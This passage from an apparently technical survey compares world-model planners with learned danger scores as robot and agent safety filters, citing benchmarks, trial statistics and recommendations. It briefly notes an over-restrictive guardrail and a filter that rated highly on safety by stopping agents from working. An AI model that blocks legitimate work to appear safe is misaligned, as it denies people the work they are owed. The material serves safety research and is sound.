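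To compare them, the researchers measured what they called overlap. They sorted the recorded latent states into 100 groups of similar states and the actions into 9 groups of similar pushes, which gives 900 cells, one for each pairing of a state group with an action group. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. For example, if 50 of 100 safe actions are in a cell with no hazards, 30 are in a cell with one hazard, and 20 are in a cell with many, the overlap is 50 percent.

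The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe actions in that cell, and refusing only these cells is enough to stop every recorded hazard.

A real filter can make finer distinctions, because its classifier reads the latent state itself instead of the cell number. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of classifier for each design and set its threshold for a miss rate of 2 percent:

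| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15% | 30% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 3% | 16% |

All three filters missed about 2 percent of hazards, as expected from calibration, but the filter with the separate encoder missed far fewer of the hazards that the block caused. The paired scenes from the same study showed that the other two filters barely responded to the block. They still met the overall limit because most hazards involved walls, so a designer who checked only the overall miss rate would not have noticed their weakness with the block.

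The designs differ more as the permitted miss rate falls. At 0.2 percent, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28 percent of safe actions, while the other two refused 67 and 64 percent. At 20 percent, all three refused about 4 percent.

Overlap is a useful diagnostic, but its value depends on the size of the cells. The separate encoder's overlap falls to 37 percent with 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, so overlaps are comparable only at the same resolution. The classifier also matters, even when the filter has the right information. At the 2 percent limit, a filter with the exact position of the block refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

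The last test was to run the planner with each filter, using the same 150 random combinations of start, goal and block:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact position of the block | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
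| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut the ball off from the goal, and the last two cover all 150. The world model trained with labels had the fewest collisions of the three designs, but largely because its filter stopped the ball, much as the inverted guardrail got a high safety score by stopping agents from working. With the separate encoder, the ball reached the goal as often as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions, although it still hit something in about 7 percent of episodes.

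These results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two designs had only a single training run each. The thresholds came from random actions, while the planner chose its actions deliberately, so the 2 percent guarantee doesn't cover this last test. Mootz and colleagues list the extension to planned actions as future work. The case for a separate encoder is strong where the planner's latent state no longer represents the hazard, but nobody has shown that this usually happens.

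### Testing the whole agent

A world model that is accurate on average can still lead to an accident. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The world model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. The prediction error may last only a moment, so it would hardly change an average over thousands of predictions.

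A test should therefore count failures per episode as well as prediction errors. The failures show how safe the agent is, and the prediction errors help explain why it failed. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws starting points from the conditions expected in use, runs the complete controller with its filter, and counts the runs that enter the failure set. Because the filter is active during these runs, the test includes the situations that the filter's interventions create.

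Most robot simulators record only whether the robot finished the task, so they miss other failures. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of damage to two simulators. Every object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses health when contact forces exceed a limit set for that object. In one of the simulators, objects also lose health when they get too hot, too cold or too wet. The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most of which offer a shortcut that risks damage.

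NVIDIA's robot policy GR00T, without extra training for these tasks, opened a microwave door in 92 percent of runs and turned on a stove in 88 percent. It did so without damage in only 4 percent of the microwave runs and 8 percent of the stove runs. An ordinary benchmark would have counted every completed run as a success, whether or not the robot caused damage.

The damage measure is an approximation, and users have to set the limits for each object by hand, so it can count a scratch that nobody would mind as damage. Training with it still made a real robot arm safer. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health values, and another on a larger set from which they had removed every demonstration that damaged something. They tested each policy in 20 trials, split evenly between shelving a cereal box and pouring water. The first policy behaved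 unsafely in 15 trials and the second in 3, and both completed about the same number of tasks.

*OopsieVerse* measures damage after it happens. Other benchmarks from 2026 test the warning or the choice that follows it:

- *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) asks models to warn of a collision before contact, and includes near misses to catch false alarms.
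- *CAPSafe* (2026) tests both judgements of single actions and the execution of whole household plans. Showing models examples of safe plans consistently helped them complete tasks safely, while abstract safety guidelines helped only proprietary models.
- *EmbodiSafety* (2026) contains 1,092 tasks about a single situation and 540 about a sequence of events. It distinguishes dangers that the agent should deal with itself from those where it should call a person. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the reference models, made fully correct decisions in 56.1 percent of the single situations and 61.5 percent of the sequences.

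Tests also need conditions that the agent hasn't trained on. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a program to generate randomly varied dangerous scenes for robots, so a policy can't simply memorise them. Testers should report results for unfamiliar conditions separately. If a car completes 900 dry runs without a crash and crashes in 10 of 100 wet ones, its overall crash rate is 1 percent, but the rate is zero on dry roads and 10 percent on wet ones.

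### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

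| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the first two figures, which help in interpreting many robot results. For example, the robot using the filter with an infrared camera lifted the pan of hot wax in all 20 trials, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 7.

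A tester who accepts less confidence needs fewer episodes. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 59. If one episode fails, the number needed for 90 percent confidence rises from 45 to 77, so testers should decide on the number of episodes beforehand instead of adding more until the result looks good.

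Comparing two agents takes even more runs. *Physical AI* calculates that each agent needs about 356 independent trials to reliably distinguish a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent. Many robot papers report 10 or 20. *RoboLab* (2026) points out that with 10 trials and a success rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

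All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Three hundred runs with the same table, lighting and cup provide much less evidence about other kitchens than 300 runs in different kitchens.

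## Choosing between a world model and a directly learned danger signal

Builders have to choose a design before they have an agent to test, and the choice depends mostly on what they already know about the danger. If they can write a rule that recognises a failure and have plenty of uneventful data, a world model is usually the better start. If they can recognise the danger when it occurs but can't simulate it well, a directly learned danger signal makes more sense. Many recent systems combine the two.

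| What the builder must decide | Model-based design | Direct danger model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed beforehand | A test for failure that works on predicted states | Labels that show which experiences ended badly |
| Data | Ordinary experience that covers the relevant speeds, objects and actions | The same, plus enough failures or near-failures |
| Failures during training | Few, if the model is accurate near the danger | Usually some, unless a simulator or other people supply them |
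| Computation while acting | Anything from none, if a trained policy acts alone, to tens of thousands of predictions per action | One quick score per candidate action |
| A new definition of failure | Change the test, then plan or practise again in the model | Relabel the data, usually collect more, and retrain |
| Guarantee | Safe choices, if the predicted set always contains the true outcome | A limited chance of failure, if the score is exact |

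With either design, the builder can also set a conformal threshold to limit missed hazards.

### Ordinary experience and examples of failure

A dynamics model learns from every step, because each step shows how an action changed the state. A danger model, such as a safety critic, also needs steps that led to failure. Suppose a car records 100,000 steps of driving without a crash. All of them are useful for training the dynamics model, but the failure signal is always 0, so a safety critic can fit them perfectly by giving every action a score of 0.

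The choice matters most when the definition of failure changes. A danger score combines the dynamics, the agent's later behaviour and the failure set in one number, so the builder can't replace the failure set separately. A dynamics model doesn't depend on the failure set, so the builder can keep it and change only the test for failure.

Suppose a new rule forbids the braking car to pass a school crossing at more than 5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the car needs 1 s and 7.5 m to slow down enough. Holding speed for one more half-second step covers another 5 m, so the agent should refuse to hold speed within 12.5 m of the crossing. The agent can calculate this distance from a model of the brakes without any new driving. A critic that learned about walls assigns a low danger score to the open road before the crossing. The builder could relabel the old recordings, but if no recorded car passed a crossing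 too fast, every new label would be 0.

Reuse works only if the model represents where the crossing is, just as a rule about overheating needs a latent state that tracks temperature. The builder also has to test the agent again, because a changed cost can invalidate the way a planner ranks its plans, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested a related kind of reuse. Its agent explored a simulated pendulum for ten episodes without any task. When then given the goal of swinging the pendulum upright, it planned with the model it had already learned and did well at once. The safety rule stayed the same, so this supports reuse for a new danger only indirectly. AnySafe is closer to the case of the crossing because it accepts a picture of a new failure without retraining, although its user can only specify failures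 that resemble recorded scenes.

### Head-to-head experiments

Thomas and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on four simulated robots. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid failed by falling over, and a running cheetah failed if its head touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have built safety into the reward. They compared SMBPO with four methods that use a safety critic and no dynamics model:

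- the model-free version of Recovery RL
- SQRL
- a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty on risk to meet a limit
- RCPO, which subtracts a penalty based on the critic's score from the reward.

Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. SMBPO earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more, with far fewer violations.

The test measures the value of knowing the failure set as well as the value of a model. SMBPO could check any imagined state against the designer's rule, while the critics had to learn from failures. With the discount factors and thresholds that Thomas and colleagues used, a critic also gives only one to three steps of warning before a failure that is certain to happen, whereas SMBPO imagined ten steps ahead. The researchers tuned these settings, but the longest warning from any combination they tried is four steps. A critic that gave earlier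 warnings might have narrowed the gap.

A dynamics model alone doesn't make an agent safe. Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm that SMBPO builds on, which has the same kind of model but no penalty for failure. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found a much larger difference in a car-racing game where the agent is supposed to avoid skidding. DreamerV3, a world-model agent that ignores skidding, earned a reward of 775 per episode and had a wheel skidding on 580 steps. SafeDreamer, which adds a limit on skidding to DreamerV3, earned 763 and averaged 0.04 skidding steps per episode.

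Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They used two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, in which a simple robot and a car had to reach goals without entering hazards. Over five runs, the model-free methods reduced their costs but struggled to earn reward, and SafeDreamer did better on both. In these tasks SafeDreamer calculated the cost from its predicted observations instead of learning it, so it too had a ready-made test for failure. The paper's best-known figure, a 94.3 percent reduction in cost, comes from a comparison with LAMBDA, another world-model method, so it is not evidence against direct danger models.

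In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test runs with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with reward shaping, a model-free method, arrived 72 percent of the time with a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer had learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense. Both agents were trained and tested on the same road, so the result doesn't show how either would perform on another road.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) make a broader comparison in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. Their method, SPOWL, plans three steps ahead in a world model and can fall back on a trained policy. They gave every agent numerical inputs and 5 million training steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table covers four of the tasks and gives reward, then cost per episode. The number after a model-free method is its cost limit per episode.

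| Method | World model | Simple robot, reach goals | Car, reach goals | Simple robot, press buttons | Four-legged ant, reach goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | 26.9, 1.5 | 31.3, 1.0 | 10.0, 5.4 | 38.9, 2.0 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 12.0, 10.3 | 6.6, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0 |
| TD-MPC2, which ignores safety | Yes | 27.5, 52.3 | 34.8, 51.2 | 33.4, 103.3 | 61.0, 70.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 2 | No | 8.5, 13.5 | 3.5, 7.5 | 0.2, 43.7 | 0.2, 0 |
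| CPO, 25 | No | 19.2, 31.0 | 21.6, 25.6 | 1.3, 22.8 | 0, 0 |
| CVPO, 25 | No | 15.3, 22.9 | 20.2, 34.8 | 10.1, 53.6 | 4.3, 41.5 |

SPOWL's world model is based on TD-MPC2, so the difference between the two agents' rows comes mainly from how they handle cost. SPOWL gave up little reward for safety when a wheeled agent had to reach goals, but 70 percent when the task was to press buttons among moving obstacles.

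The direct methods sometimes matched or exceeded the world models' reward, but at a much higher cost. CPO earned more reward than SafeDreamer with both the simple robot and the car, and CVPO matched SPOWL's reward for pressing buttons. When PPO-Lagrangian was limited to a cost of 2, it earned less reward and incurred more cost than SafeDreamer with both the simple robot and the car. A builder who can tolerate 25 units of cost per episode could therefore reasonably choose either design, while a strict limit favours a world model.

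These figures also depend on who runs the test. With camera images, Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward on the simple robot's goal task with almost no safety violations, a far better result than the one in this table. SafeDreamer's result with the ant has a technical cause, since the method needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's can end sooner. Five million steps is also little training for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which discard their data after each update.

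The two approaches perform more similarly on robot arms that work from camera images. In the tests for *SafeDojo*, its world-model method and the model-free SafeVLA were level on average when the obstacles were in unfamiliar positions. SafeVLA safely completed more of the tasks that vary the object (62.5 percent against 55.5), while SafeDojo safely completed more of the long tasks (26.5 percent against 19).

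### Failures while the agent is still learning

A safe final policy can follow a dangerous training period. In the goal task with the simple robot, SPOWL's final policy had a safety cost of 1.5 per episode, but its cost during training averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps. SafeDreamer's total was about 80,000 and CPO's was about 137,500, roughly twice SPOWL's. Even SPOWL's total is too high for any robot that works near people to learn this way. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations early in training remain a problem.

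An agent can avoid entering unsafe states during training by practising only in a world model. The agents in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* entered none because they trained entirely inside a simulator learned from data. In a car-racing task, a model-free agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, but it had no instruction to avoid the grass, so the comparison overstates the world model's advantage. The count of zero also excludes any unsafe states entered while people or agents recorded the simulator's training data.

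ActSafe is designed for an agent that has to learn in the real environment. It keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data so far, and allows a policy π only if

max over f in the set of J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where J_c(π, f) is the expected total cost of an episode if f is the true model, and d is the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and three plausible models predict costs of 1, 2 and 9 for some policy. The agent may not use that policy yet. It first explores with policies that are already allowed, choosing those whose outcomes it is least sure about. If the new data rule out the model that predicted 9, the policy becomes available. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect those data, and would stay with the policies it started with.

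The ActSafe paper by As and colleagues proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof requires a known cost function, at least one policy that is safe from the start, and dynamics smooth enough to bound the errors of a statistical model called a Gaussian process. In the pendulum task and a similar one with a cart and pole, where a Gaussian process is practical, ActSafe had no violations during exploration, but a version that relied on the average prediction did.

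For camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. Over ten runs per task, this version had far fewer violations than CPO, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. Every agent in this test first had 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. The researchers compare this period to practice under supervision and say that a randomly initialised network can't be safe without some such preparation, so a model-based design still needs a safe setting in which to start training.

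Even where the proof applies, it limits only the expected cost, and *Physical AI* notes that this does not guarantee the safety of any single run. The guarantees for direct danger models are no stronger in practice, because SQRL's proof needs an exact critic. A builder who needs a stated failure rate has to measure it on the finished agent.

### When a direct score is the better choice

The clearest advantage of a directly learned danger signal is speed. The planning version of SafeDreamer samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps each and improves them over six rounds, or about 45,000 predicted steps per decision. The cautious critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues scores at most 100 candidate actions. Huang and colleagues therefore also built a version of SafeDreamer that, like SMBPO, trains in the world model and then acts without planning. This moves the computation into training, where a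 single run of SMBPO could take 72 hours on one graphics processor. Designers can therefore still use a world model for training when the on-board computer is too slow to plan at every step.

A direct score also doesn't compound errors through a chain of predictions. This helps most when the outcome depends on physical contact. An experienced waiter can see that a tray of glasses is badly loaded, and could easily label photographs of such trays. Predicting which glass will slide, and when, requires knowing the friction of the tray and the exact tilt of the hand. *Physical AI* notes that a safety filter's guarantees depend on how faithfully its simplified model represents the world, and that a faithful model is hard to achieve for manipulation with a lot of contact.

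A danger estimate based on the current state and the proposed action worked better than one based on predicted states alone, both in the experiments with SafeDojo and in those with the four-legged robot on rough ground.

The argument for a directly learned danger signal is strongest for hazards that develop quickly and look much the same each time. The labels describe what happened in situations like the recorded ones, so the score is of little help with a new kind of object or a new rule. The method also needs enough bad examples, which are plentiful for badly loaded restaurant trays but should be rare for near-meltdowns at a nuclear plant.

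### Learning a danger value inside a world model

A hybrid predicts a few steps with a model and lets a learned danger value estimate everything after that. SPOWL, for example, estimates the cost of a plan as

c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^(H−1) c_{H−1} + γ^H V_c(s_H),

where c_t is the predicted cost at step t, H is the horizon and V_c(s_H) is the estimated cost from the last predicted state onwards. The value covers what the short horizon misses. The braking car at 20 m/s, 35 m from a wall, predicts no contact within four steps, but a danger value that recognises its last predicted position as lost gives the correct warning.

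Huang and colleagues found evidence that a planner needs a danger value even when its world model is perfect. They gave one planner the true simulator and a 15-step horizon, but no danger value. It struggled to stay safe in the task with moving obstacles, which they attribute to the missing value. In SPOWL's tests, agents that added up only the predicted costs over three steps detected some dangers too late. A limit of 1 unit of cost per three-step plan would also permit about 70 units over a 200-step episode.

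Using a danger value also introduces errors. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the value is high almost everywhere, and in SPOWL's tests a fixed limit on it stopped the agent from exploring. SPOWL instead accepts a plan if it looks at least as rewarding and as safe as what the trained policy would do. Latyshev and colleagues also compared ways to combine the estimates of an ensemble. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, taking the highest made the solutions worse, and taking the average worked best.

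The value also inherits the world model's errors because it learns from the model's latent states. When Huang and colleagues stopped training SafeDreamer's world model to reconstruct its camera images, the agent's cost no longer fell. A larger latent state reduced cost further. Both results suggest that the value can only predict hazards that the latent state retains. Latyshev and colleagues found that reconstruction in SPOWL clearly reduced reward without improving safety, but their agents received distances and speeds directly, so there was less information for an encoder to lose.

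Small errors in estimated cost also make it harder to tell safe states from unsafe ones. SafeDreamer's cost estimate is slightly above 0 even in completely safe states. With a limit of 0, its planner might reject every plan, so SafeDreamer sets the limit at 2 for image tasks. It also reports that giving unsafe steps more weight in training could reduce cost, because such steps are rare in the data.

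A hybrid's danger value is therefore not an independent check on its world model. If the encoder misses an obstacle, the predicted path looks clear and the danger value also indicates that it is safe. Wang and colleagues warn that a filter that shares the planner's camera stream, map or latent state can fail at the same time as the planner, and they recommend layers that rely on partly independent evidence. One way to add such a layer is a separate safety encoder, as in the maze study by Mootz and colleagues, and a bumper switch or force sensor is a cheaper option.

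### Where closed-loop evidence is thin

A closed-loop test lets the agent act on its predictions and records what happens next. Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works available up to September 2026 and found that few trace a prediction all the way to its consequence. Many measure model accuracy or how often an agent fails, without showing that model errors caused the failures. An agent may crash because its model was wrong, because the cost function left something out or because the brakes responded late, and each cause needs a different fix.

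They recommend a test that would help a builder decide between designs. The tester takes one starting situation and a fixed list of candidate plans, and evaluates every plan both in the world model and in an independent simulator. The gap between the best safe plan and the plan that the model prefers is

U(best plan) − U(plan chosen by the model),

where U is the usefulness of a plan according to the independent simulator. The tester also counts the dangerous plans among the model's favourites. A direct danger model could rank the same plans, which would make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues found no established protocol of this kind, and the experiments described above compare whole agents that differ in many ways at once.

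There is even less evidence on how these methods perform as an agent changes over time. Most studies in the survey test one detector or one version of an agent, but a deployed agent gets new sensors, data and software. An update to the encoder can invalidate a danger threshold even if the world model has become more accurate. According to the survey, SafeDreamer's results come from simulation, and whether they transfer to real systems is still an open question. The same is true of the head-to-head tests of SMBPO, SPOWL and ActSafe. SafeDojo, by contrast, was tested on real robot arms. It had the best average results, with 70 percent of attempts completed safely across five tasks, but the researchers urge caution because they ran few trials.

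### A robot arm, a car and a software agent

For a robot arm, the choice depends first on how often the hazards will change. An arm that does one job with one known hazard, such as spilling sweets, can manage with a safety critic and a backup movement, because people can easily stage a few hundred spills. A world model is worth building if the arm gets new objects and new forbidden areas every week. The failures it learns from can come from a simulator, as they did for SafeDojo, which needed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task on the real robot. In either case, the danger estimate should have its own encoder, and a force limit that doesn't depend on the cameras should be able to stop the arm.

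The case for prediction with a world model is strongest for a car, because engineers understand braking well, they can state most failures as rules, and nobody can accept crashes as training data. The model should give a range of braking distances, and the planner should use the longest plausible one and look further ahead at higher speeds. Pedestrians and other drivers are harder to simulate than brakes, so for them I would add a direct danger score trained on recorded near-misses. The score could slow the car down but never overrule a predicted collision. With either design, the car also needs to test its grip while it still has room to stop.

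Software agents can rehearse some of their actions exactly. An agent can run a database migration on a copy and inspect the result, which is better than any learned prediction of that step, but it can't rehearse sending an email to a customer. Verbal lookahead takes seconds per action and a compact danger score takes milliseconds, so it makes sense to score every action and use lookahead on those with high scores. Actions that can't be undone, such as payments, deletions and publication, should get lookahead whatever their score, because the fast model may miss the danger.

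The check must also be able to block actions, and it should be separate from the agent's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, ClawKeeper, which combines written policies and enforcement in the agent's plugins with a separate watcher that can interrupt the agent. For the few actions that are never acceptable, such as deleting the production database, the builder needs neither a world model nor a learned danger signal and can instead withhold the password.
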